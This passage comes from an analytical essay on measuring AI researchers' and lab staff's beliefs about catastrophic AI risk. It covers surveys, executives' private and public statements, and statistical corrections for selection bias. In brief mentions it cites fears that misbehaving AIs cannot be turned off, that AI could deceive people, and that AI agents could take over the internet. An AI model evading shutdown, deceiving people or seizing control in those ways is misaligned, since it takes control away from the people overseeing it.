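This objection has some merit, but the question doesn't force anyone to give a high number, and about a quarter of respondents to the latest survey wrote 1% or less. The objection is strongest against the small figures in the middle of the range and less convincing for the 26% who wrote 25% or more. The survey is good evidence that few researchers rule out a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that half of them have a considered belief that it is at least 10% likely.

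Respondents who give high estimates of catastrophic risk can still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. They could truthfully describe themselves to a reporter as hopeful or worried, depending on the question.

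University College London (UCL) Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how its team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting any answers. The title includes the answer to its own question, "Our survey suggests not". The survey is probably the origin of the claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction.

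The question asked what concerned researchers most, so the answers don't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and is certain that AI will spread disinformation could easily write "disinformation". Even if half of all researchers put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, only 3% could name it first.

Still, answers to an open question show what is on people's minds. If half of the researchers had internalized a 10% chance that everyone dies, far more than 3% should have thought of it unprompted. Many who write 10% when asked for a number probably don't think much about the risk otherwise. This fits Leo Gao's view that employees often have no firm opinion about where their field is heading.

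The UCL survey has a larger non-response problem than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace's defence of the group's methods, gives a 4% response rate for a survey 53% larger than the 2023 one. This is apparently the UCL survey, and the rate would mean roughly 100,000 invitations. Grace has an interest in the comparison, but a 4% response rate does leave more room for bias than the 15% rate in 2023, and 4,000 replies don't make up for it.

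IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds to the confusion by mentioning a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure is a probability and is unrelated to the other 3%, which is a share of people.

The same article mainly concerns a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they rated 24 risks in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. An expert could therefore give such an event a 30% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance.

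### The same question at a conference and at Harvard

Who is recruited for a survey can change the answer even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

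The Harvard question differed slightly from the original, adding "unimpeded" in brackets and offering ranges to choose from, and it came more than two years later. But these changes would need to have a very large effect to turn 5% into 50%. A simpler explanation is that the event mostly attracted people who were already worried.

People who work on these risks fall in between. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk asked the attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%. Even the least worried of them said 5%, the same as the median AI researcher in 2023. (The question didn't mention AI, so some of the risk may come from elsewhere.)

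| Group | Median | Mean | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | none given |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | none given |
| Attendees of the existential-risk summit, 2026 | 25% | 34% | before 2100 |
| Audience at the Harvard event | about 50% | 50.5% | none given |

One online commenter on the summit's results complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with certain ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers accepted part of this criticism but thought it mattered less than the commenter did, since many attendees had considered the questions long before the summit.

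Opinions also vary by employer within the field. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. Of the 44 who responded, those from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates of the risk than the rest. A survey of that institute alone would have given a badly mistaken picture of even the other specialists' views.

Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) separates safety researchers from other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average scores for four of the statements.

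| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers on every line, while safety researchers gave very different ones on the first three. People's views seem to depend more on what they work on than on who employs them. If the same is true inside a frontier lab, the views of its safety team are a poor guide to those of its product engineers.

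However, the groups are very small. Field's percentages are consistent with about 57 academics and 14 people from industry, and the safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of seven. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field also belonged. With so few people, the 0.3 gap between academics and industry on the first line is not meaningful, but the 1.7 gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to dismiss.

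Respondents could agree that researchers should think about catastrophic risks without expecting a catastrophe. Across all groups, 77% agreed with the last statement in the table and 43% with the first, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field suggests that learning about the risks might make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

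### Whether researchers want to slow down

In early October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% thought the development of the most advanced systems should slow down. A month later, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two reports probably describe the same survey, with the second figure combining those who would slow development and those who would stop it.

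Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The group is also broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, because it includes people whose only papers are preprints. Authors can post preprints online before peer review, so a student could qualify.

Nearly two-thirds of these researchers thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Like Coxon's "could", "plausible" doesn't specify how likely they thought this was. Almost half of them expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the major dangers came from how people use AI and how its spread affects society.

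Earlier results were no more decisive. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should get higher priority. In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey, apparently the UCL one, in which four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't advance as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Someone could reject the highest possible speed and still want AI to develop very fast.

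The American public seems at least as keen as the researchers to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 55% said slowing it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The wording differs too much for an exact comparison with the researchers, but people clearly don't need inside knowledge of the technology to want to slow it down.

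### Asking lab staff directly

None of these surveys drew a random sample of frontier-lab employees. Some respondents surely work at a frontier lab, but the published averages combine their answers with those of academics and staff of other companies.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) surveyed a more relevant group. It interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities about AI systems that take over AI research, the development that frightened Coxon most. They disagreed about the risks, how soon this might happen and whether it would lead to an explosive increase in capabilities. That is evidence against a consensus among senior researchers. But the interviewers chose people working on this problem, and a sample of 25 that mixes company and university researchers can't show what share of any lab is worried.

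A lab could survey its own staff much more cheaply than AI Impacts can, because it has a complete list of them and can give them time to answer. Suppose Anthropic picked 300 of its 5,300 employees at random and 240 replied, half of them giving a p(doom) of at least 10% by 2036. Depending on the views of the other 60, between 40% and 60% of the 300 would hold that view, and sampling error would add about six points on either side. Those 240 answers would be better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than another 2,000 from conference authors.

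A survey of lab staff would be useful only if employees trusted that their managers couldn't see who wrote what. An outside organisation could promise that more credibly than the lab, provided the lab gave it the staff list and agreed in advance to let it publish whatever it found.

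## What executives say in private and in public

The leading AI companies have few executives, and most of them have talked about catastrophic risk on the record, so outsiders hardly need a survey to learn which of them claim to be worried. But an executive may say different things to co-founders, staff, investors, judges, legislators and reporters. The main question about executives is therefore which of their statements outsiders hear and whom the speaker was trying to persuade, whereas for ordinary employees it is which people outsiders hear from.

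### Why founders are unusual

Several labs exist because their founders held strong views about AI. Elon Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to put safety first, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports.

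Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI didn't launch until that December, so he could not have been reacting to one of its unreleased models. A founder's fear is therefore poor evidence of how working closely with powerful models affects people.

Executives tend to sound calmer about AI risk if their companies began with a purpose other than building AGI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company leaders' public statements in 2025. It found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while Google's did not. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind to build AGI. Sundar Pichai, who rose through the ranks at Google when it was mainly a search company, told an AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing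 out".

### Comparing executives with themselves

Comparing an executive's private statements with his own public ones keeps fixed differences between people, such as temperament or how early they began to worry, from distorting the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% in private and 10% in the press, and that another says 4% and 2%. Each executive's private estimate is twice his public one. Comparing the first one's leaked email with the second one's interview would instead give a factor of ten, mostly because the two people differ.

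Private and public statements can only be compared if they come from about the same time, because people change their minds. The comparison also depends on which private statements come to light. Over a year, an executive might privately say 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 20%, depending on his mood and the news, and tell reporters the average, 12%. He would seem to be hiding his fear if only the 20% came to light, or exaggerating for the press if only the 5% did.

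Private statements aren't always candid, either. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said no when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth. Her testimony alone doesn't establish that he lied, but executives clearly have reasons to mislead colleagues as well as the public. Comparing private and public statements therefore shows how a message changes with its audience, but not which version the speaker believes.

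### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

The best private record comes from Musk's lawsuit, although discovery overrepresents the founders and the periods when they were quarrelling. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines emails from the court file with others that OpenAI published. Most of the messages between 2015 and 2018 concern money, hiring, computers and control of the company. They occasionally mention the danger of AI, often as a reason for some other decision.

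In May 2015, for example, Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". These remarks are milder than his public prediction that year that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Yet he had a reason to sound worried in private, since he wanted Musk's support and Musk had already called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat".

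Much of the fear in the emails is that one person would control AGI. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become the dictator. OpenAI still says it rejected those terms because his sole control would have been dangerous, which is also the explanation that suits it best. Someone can fear a tyrant with an obedient AI and still think extinction unlikely, so these messages are weak evidence of anyone's p(doom).

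In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had to put more effort into the problem of controlling AI, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that the company wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, the company's public statement of principles. In it, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with any careful project that got close to AGI first. The concern and the policy are much the same as in Brockman's email, but the Charter doesn't mention extinction.

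This pair fits Coxon's claim that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the public. The evidence is imperfect because the charter represents the whole company's position and Brockman's email only his own. He also put the sentence under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he saw the company's concern for safety as an asset as well as a duty. According to the compilation, OpenAI published this email itself, and it had good reason to pick that one because it had been accused of betraying its mission.

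Another pair of private and public statements concerns openness. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group might use that science to build something unsafe. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, which said it might be better not to release a potentially dangerous technology immediately but didn't mention recruitment.

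### Musk under oath

Musk testified in 2026 that he had "extreme concerns" about AI. Geo News' *Elon Musk warns of ‘apocalyptic’ AI risks in OpenAI trial* reports that he also told the court "we all could die" and compared the worst case to the *Terminator* films. The judge eventually cut him off, saying "They got it. It's enough," according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026).

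Testifying under oath makes a forecast little more credible, since nobody can prove that a witness doesn't believe it. Musk's alarm also helped his case, because the more dangerous AI is, the worse it looks to turn a charity set up to make it safe into a business. But he had voiced similar fears before the trial. He told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and a year later, at a summit in Saudi Arabia, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. The judge pointed out that he had started his own AI company despite these risks. He could still think the risk is large and either be willing to take it or think others would take it more carelessly.

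### Altman since 2015

Altman's public and private statements go back far enough to compare them at several points in time. The Future of Life Institute collected those up to 2025, and The Irish Times published the account of the 2026 staff meeting.

| Year | Audience | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The public | AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" |
| 2015 | Musk, by email | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first |
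| 2023 | The press | AI could mean "lights out for all of us" |
| 2023 | The Senate | The government should license AI developers and require outside audits |
| 2025 | Readers of his blog | Living through the arrival of superhuman AI will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| 2025 | Congress | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI |
| 2026 | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become normal |

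His public tone grew calmer between 2023 and 2025, and his view of regulation changed with it. He may have become less afraid as the models improved without disaster, and seen less need for rules. Or he may have decided that he no longer wanted the rules and stopped saying things that encouraged them. A private message from 2025 could help show which explanation is right, but none has become public. OpenAI continued to express more concern in writing. In November 2025 the company described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and discussed whether the whole field should slow down to study them.

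By September 2026, Altman was saying much the same thing in private and in public. Within days of the staff meeting, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman quickly agreed with it in public. This seems to count against Coxon, but only weakly, because a speech to a large staff is not very private.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's prospectus

No comparable archive of Amodei's private messages exists. He has, however, addressed very different public audiences within a short time.

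Amodei said at an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse of AI, so his probability of extinction alone could be well below 25%.

A year later, he wrote in his essay that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. That month he also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic published its prospectus in October. In a letter to prospective shareholders, its founders wrote that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", Boston 25 News reports. The company also warned in the prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures,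 which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

Investors thus got a milder version than the essay's readers. thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling AI mostly as ordinary engineering. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei shared the letter with his co-founders, and lawyers shape any prospectus. Still, the milder version is hard to reconcile with the idea that he uses fear to raise money.

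The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor guide to what a company's leaders fear. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are routine. Few executives talk about extinction as freely as Musk, yet SpaceX, which owns his AI company, devoted only about 14% of its prospectus to risks, while Anthropic devoted about 31% of its draft, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

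The same article reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. A sceptic could fairly ask why people who see a one-in-four chance of disaster don't give safety a larger share. Safety research may need less computing power than building models does. Anthropic's leaders also think they have to keep up with their rivals, which may limit the share they give to safety however frightened they are.

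### Executives who say they aren't worried

Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed the danger for a decade. A New York Times reporter's message in the OpenAI emails quotes him calling Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. He has since softened a little, saying in 2024 that it made sense to worry about biological weapons, but he called AI deceiving people one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about extinction "complete B.S." that year.

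The little that has emerged about Zuckerberg's private views points the same way. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. The invitation doesn't show whether he was worried himself, since he had a business to protect either way. The texts from Zuckerberg to Musk that SFist describes from the trial are about politics and the lawsuit, and give no sign that he is secretly afraid. LeCun has since left Meta, so it would be useful to compare his current views on extinction with those he expressed as an employee.

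An executive might also expect AI to cause human extinction and not mind. Musk testified that he once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said it would be fine as long as the AI survived. This is a rival's account of an old conversation, and it doesn't show how likely Page thought extinction was.

### Testing the marketing explanation

Critics suspect that executives issue warnings to raise their companies' value or to invite favourable regulation. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* mentions another suspected motive, the wish to look like the best people to manage the technology. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that Amodei answered such critics on television by saying that his concerns were genuine and that "we're calling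 it as best we can". An executive whose warnings were only marketing would say the same, so documents are a better test of what executives believe.

| Explanation | Private messages should be | Investors should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Executives soften their fears for the public | Blunter than public statements | A mild version |
| The alarm is marketing | Calmer than public statements, with plans to use fear to sell | A vivid version |
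| The alarm is sincere and open | About as alarmed as public statements | Much the same as everyone else |

In the emails, no founder privately dismisses a danger that he warned about in public. This is some evidence that the warnings were sincere, because Musk's lawyers had thousands of pages to search, and an email from Altman mocking the idea of extinction would have helped them argue that the mission was a pretence from the start. But it isn't conclusive. The judge kept the dangers of AI largely out of the trial. Altman also told Musk in December 2018 that he preferred not to discuss fundraising or hardware by email, and someone who was faking fear might be at least as careful not to reveal it in writing.

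OpenAI's launch also fits poorly with the marketing explanation. In December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent and that the press would mostly quote its opening. Each then drafted an opening about benefiting humanity, and neither draft mentioned that AI might be dangerous.

A weaker version of this explanation has better support, because these companies clearly do use their caution to sell themselves. In June 2015, Altman suggested holding back a letter on AI regulation until OpenAI was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Brockman wanted OpenAI to keep the moral high ground. Anthropic presents its stock-market listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI and tells investors that its approach differs from "that of a typical company", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*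 reports. But a frightened founder has as much reason to advertise his company's care as a cynical one, so this is hardly evidence that the fear is fake.

If spreading fear helped sell AI, one would expect Zuckerberg and Pichai to do it too. Their silence is only modest evidence that it doesn't help, because Meta and Google may have more to lose from regulation than to gain from sounding powerful.

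Even some harsh critics doubt that money explains the alarm at AI labs. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that executives such as Altman and Amodei believe in a kind of technological salvation and see themselves as its prophets. He thinks the labs could give up their most dangerous work, on hacking agents that run for days without supervision, and lose almost none of their projected revenue. The wider effort to build AI that improves itself seems harder to give up, since thezvi's report on Anthropic's prospectus says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Newport may be right about the ideology, in which case the executives mean what they say, but the commercial pressure looks real as well.

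### Whether executives sound calmer in the press

Coxon's claim is harder to test, because he joined OpenAI in 2023 and nearly all the released emails date from before 2020. The evidence from those earlier years is mixed. Brockman was blunter in private than OpenAI was in public, but Altman's public statements in 2015 were more frightening than anything he is known to have written to Musk.

One plausible reason is that Altman had no company to protect in early 2015, whereas OpenAI had staff, donors and a reputation by 2018. If so, executives should have become more guarded in public as their companies grew. Altman's calm 2025 essay and Anthropic's prospectus fit this pattern. But neither can be compared with a matching private statement, so they can't show that their writers were more afraid than they sounded.

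By the time Coxon resigned, executives were also hiding less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said publicly that "no one is prepared" for the consequences of continued rapid progress, and Amodei's essay appeared four days later. Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned fits Coxon's account, but it would be equally true if they said the same things to everyone.

Executives may well tone down their language for the press, as people in most industries do, but it is unknown whether they also understate the probability of catastrophe. An executive who tells reporters that AI carries "serious risks" and tells friends that he is terrified may have 10% in mind both times. Coxon's claim would be much easier to check if he reported what one executive told him, in which month, and what that executive was telling journalists at the time.

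## Ways to correct for selection, and a worked estimate

Scholars of the Soviet Union had the same problem as anyone who judges a lab by the people who have left it. They could not poll people inside the country, so they questioned emigrants and then had to decide how well the answers represented those who stayed.

### What émigrés could reveal about those who stayed

The best-known attempt began in 1950, when a Harvard team started interviewing Soviet refugees in Europe and the United States. MIT Libraries' *Year 99* (2011) gives the total as more than 3,000. Most of the refugees only filled in a questionnaire, but the project invited 331 to longer, formal interviews, according to Harvard Library. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer, who directed the study, based *The Soviet Citizen* (1959) on it.

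The Harvard Crimson reported that the Germans had taken most of these people out of the country against their will, as prisoners of war or workers. That removes part of the bias, since someone taken by force need not have hated Stalin. But the sample left out everyone who went home after the war, and those who stayed hoped the West would let them remain, so they had a reason to tell Americans what Americans wanted to hear.

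Inkeles and Bauer therefore couldn't work out what share of Soviet citizens supported the regime. The economist Joseph Berliner writes that the share of refugees who accepted the regime's norms is no basis for estimating the share in the population. Comparisons between groups of refugees were safer, because if leaving makes every group look more hostile by about the same amount, the excess cancels out. Young, well-educated refugees, for example, were less critical of the system than older, less educated ones.

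Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, reports that the Harvard findings held up when the Soviet government released large amounts of data and admitted foreign visitors in the mid-1950s. Millar later directed a similar project, so he isn't a neutral judge. MIT Libraries notes that later scholars have challenged a few of the book's conclusions but still cite it constantly.

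Millar's project interviewed 2,793 people who had emigrated to the United States around 1980 and tested for bias in several ways. Asked why they had left, 48% mentioned family or friends and 43% mentioned politics (they could give more than one reason). Fewer than 2% had taken part in protests or similar actions, so most were not dissidents. Where the direction of the bias was clear, the researchers used it to set a limit. For example, under 30% of the emigrants had ever read banned literature, so the share among people who stayed was probably lower.

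Most of the emigrants were Jewish, because Jews could get permission to leave most easily. The political scientist Donna Bahry sorted respondents by how strongly they identified as Jewish and compared their answers. Opinions about ethnic discrimination varied with identification, but opinions about private farming and public medical care did not, so the ethnic bias affected only some questions.

The emigrants' circumstances were also close to official Soviet statistics. They had lived in 13.5 square metres per person, compared with 12.9 for the urban population, and had worked 40.0 hours a week, compared with 40.6. This is reassuring about the survey's data on living conditions, but much less so about its data on beliefs, which couldn't be checked against trustworthy official figures. Two engineers with identical flats could have had opposite opinions of the Communist Party, and the one who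 hated it may have been more likely to leave. Millar warns that the survey's percentages are not estimates for the Soviet population, even after weighting.

Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland faced a harder case in *Witness to Transformation* (2011), a study of North Korean refugees. According to Newswise, they concluded that North Koreans think poorly of their government and distrust its explanations for their misery, and an overwhelming majority of the refugees supported unification with the South. They surveyed refugees in both China and South Korea, which helps to separate the effect of leaving North Korea from the effect of living in the South. But it can't remove the effect of leaving, because everyone they surveyed had left.

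North Korea has never opened up enough for anyone to check the results as later scholars checked Harvard's. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that researchers who question people inside the country are limited to tiny samples and few questions. The refugees' distrust of official propaganda is plausible, but the share of North Koreans who feel the same is still unknown.

These studies suggest that surveys of former lab staff are better suited to making comparisons and setting limits than to estimating the percentage of all staff who are worried. People who leave OpenAI are probably more worried than those who stay. If so, the share of all leavers who are worried is an upper limit on the share of its staff who are. A survey of leavers could also test Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, as long as leavers differ from stayers by about the same amount at junior and senior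 levels.

### Reweighting by team and seniority

The simplest correction gives less weight to people from over-represented groups. CSIS reports that 76% of North Korean refugees in the South came from two provinces on the Chinese border, which had about 13% of North Korea's population. People from those provinces were therefore about 21 times as likely as other North Koreans to be among the refugees. A researcher can count each refugee from those provinces as 0.17 of a person and each of the other refugees as 3.6 people.

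To apply the method to a lab, an analyst groups the insiders who have spoken by team, or by team and seniority, and calculates the share of speakers in each group who are worried. The analyst then averages those shares, weighting each group by its share of the lab's staff. This assumes that, within each group, worried and unworried people are equally likely to speak.

The next table shows what happens if they aren't. It uses an invented lab of 1,000 people, where 10% of the worried staff and 1% of the unworried staff in every team speak.

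| Team | Staff | Worried staff | Worried speakers | Unworried speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 80 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Research and engineering | 400 | 80 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 50 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 21 | 7.9 |

Of the speakers, 73% are worried. Reweighting by team lowers this to 65%, but the true share is 21%. Reweighting corrects for the surplus of safety researchers among the speakers, but a worried salesperson is still ten times as likely to speak as one who isn't worried.

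Reweighting would work perfectly if a person's team were the only thing that affected whether they spoke. Suppose that 10% of the safety team, 2% of the researchers and 1% of everyone else spoke, whatever they believed. Then 44% of the speakers would be worried, and reweighting would bring this down to the true share of 21%. But belief clearly influences who resigns with a warning, so reweighting can't make that evidence representative. It would help more with a survey that had a high response rate.

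It also requires knowing everyone's job. akrolsmir's copy of the July letter's signatory list includes an Anthropic recruiter and an account executive who sells to the public sector, so agreement wasn't confined to researchers. But many entries give only the company, and many others only "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe a safety researcher or an engineer who maintains servers.

### Heckman's model

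In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for selection when the thing being measured affects who is in the sample. Economists could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and women who could earn more were more likely to take one. Outsiders face the same problem with AI lab employees' beliefs, because what employees believe can affect whether they reveal it.

A simplified version gives each employee a worry score from 0 to 100 and assumes that worry and readiness to speak both follow bell curves and rise together. Then

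average worry of speakers = average worry of staff + c × λ

Here c measures how closely worry and readiness to speak are linked, and λ depends only on the share of people who speak. λ rises as that share falls, because the people who speak are then more unusual. It is 2.67 if 1% speak, 1.76 if 10% do and zero if everyone does.

The equation has two unknowns, c and the staff average, so one group of speakers isn't enough. It takes two groups with the same beliefs but different rates of speaking. Suppose that 1% of one group speak and score 60 on average, while 10% of the other speak and score 46. The 14-point difference has to come from the difference in λ, which makes c about 15 and puts the staff average at about 19. (The full method estimates every employee's chance of speaking from their characteristics, then adds the resulting λ to a regression on those who spoke.)

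Such estimates are fragile. If the second group had scored 50 instead of 46, the staff average would be 31. At a lab where only a handful of people speak in a year, the resignation of one unusually frightened employee could cause a shift of that size. The result also depends on the assumption of bell curves, but p(doom) estimates don't follow one, since many people say 1% and a few say 50% or more.

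This correction depends on finding something that changes whether people speak but has no link to what they believe. Share-vesting dates are promising because unvested shares discourage people from speaking. But vesting also depends on when someone joined, and people hired in 2023 may have different views from people hired in 2026. Comparing employees just before and just after a vesting date would remove most of that difference.

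Some problems would remain. A person who expects catastrophe by 2030 may care less about shares and leave before they vest, as Jacob Coxon did. The vesting date would then hold back moderately worried people more than very worried ones, which the model doesn't allow for. Owning a fortune in shares might also make the danger seem smaller, in which case vesting would affect what people believe as well as when they leave.

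Immigration status is a weaker candidate. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, so speaking out is riskier for visa holders than for citizens. But the two groups also differ in age, training and home country, any of which could be linked to views on AI. Comparing the same people before and after they got permanent residence would be more convincing, though they would also be older and probably richer afterward.

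Either test needs data on staff who could have spoken but didn't, because the model has to include them. Outsiders don't know the vesting dates or visa status of people they have never heard from. A lab has this information, but its employees would have good reason to object if it matched visa records to their opinions.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an outside event exposes what people would have kept hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses such an event to estimate how many corporate frauds go undiscovered. The accounting scandal that broke at the energy company Enron in late 2001 destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look hard for old frauds, as did journalists and investors betting on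 a fall in the clients' share prices.

The researchers counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. One measure was whether a company had to correct its accounts for something worse than a clerical error. Their published totals imply that about 51 of the Andersen clients (14.4%) had to do so, compared with about 117 of the others (4.9%).

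If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all their misconduct, then ordinary scrutiny catches 4.9 out of every 14.4 cases, or about 34%. Dyck and colleagues combined this with frauds that auditors uncovered and put the detection rate at 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that someone later discovered, so they estimated that about 10% were committing one, whether or not anyone discovered it.

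The evidence supports the first assumption. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more suspicious than other companies on any of eight measures, and in 2004–2006 there was again no clear difference. The second assumption is probably false, because some frauds must have gone undetected despite the extra scrutiny. The detection rate is therefore an upper limit, and fraud may be more common than the estimate.

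A similar study of a lab would need an event that revealed staff's beliefs whether or not they wanted to share them. Suppose an accident exposed every private message of a 100-person product team, and 15 members had written that they feared a catastrophe. If only 1 in 100 people on similar teams had said so publicly, then at most about 7% of worried employees (1 in 15) speak out. The true rate would be lower if others on the exposed team were afraid but never wrote it down.

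No such event has happened at an AI lab. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought far more scrutiny to OpenAI, but it also gave its staff a new reason to worry, so it changed the beliefs a researcher would want to measure. Anthropic couldn't serve as the comparison for OpenAI either, because the two attract people with different views. Beliefs are also harder to detect than fraud, which leaves traces in the accounts. Even thorough investigators can find only what someone recorded, and an engineer may never mention a fear.

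### Asking without exposing the answer

Even if a lab let researchers survey its staff, employees might not answer honestly. Indirect questioning lets researchers estimate how common a view is among staff without learning which individuals hold it.

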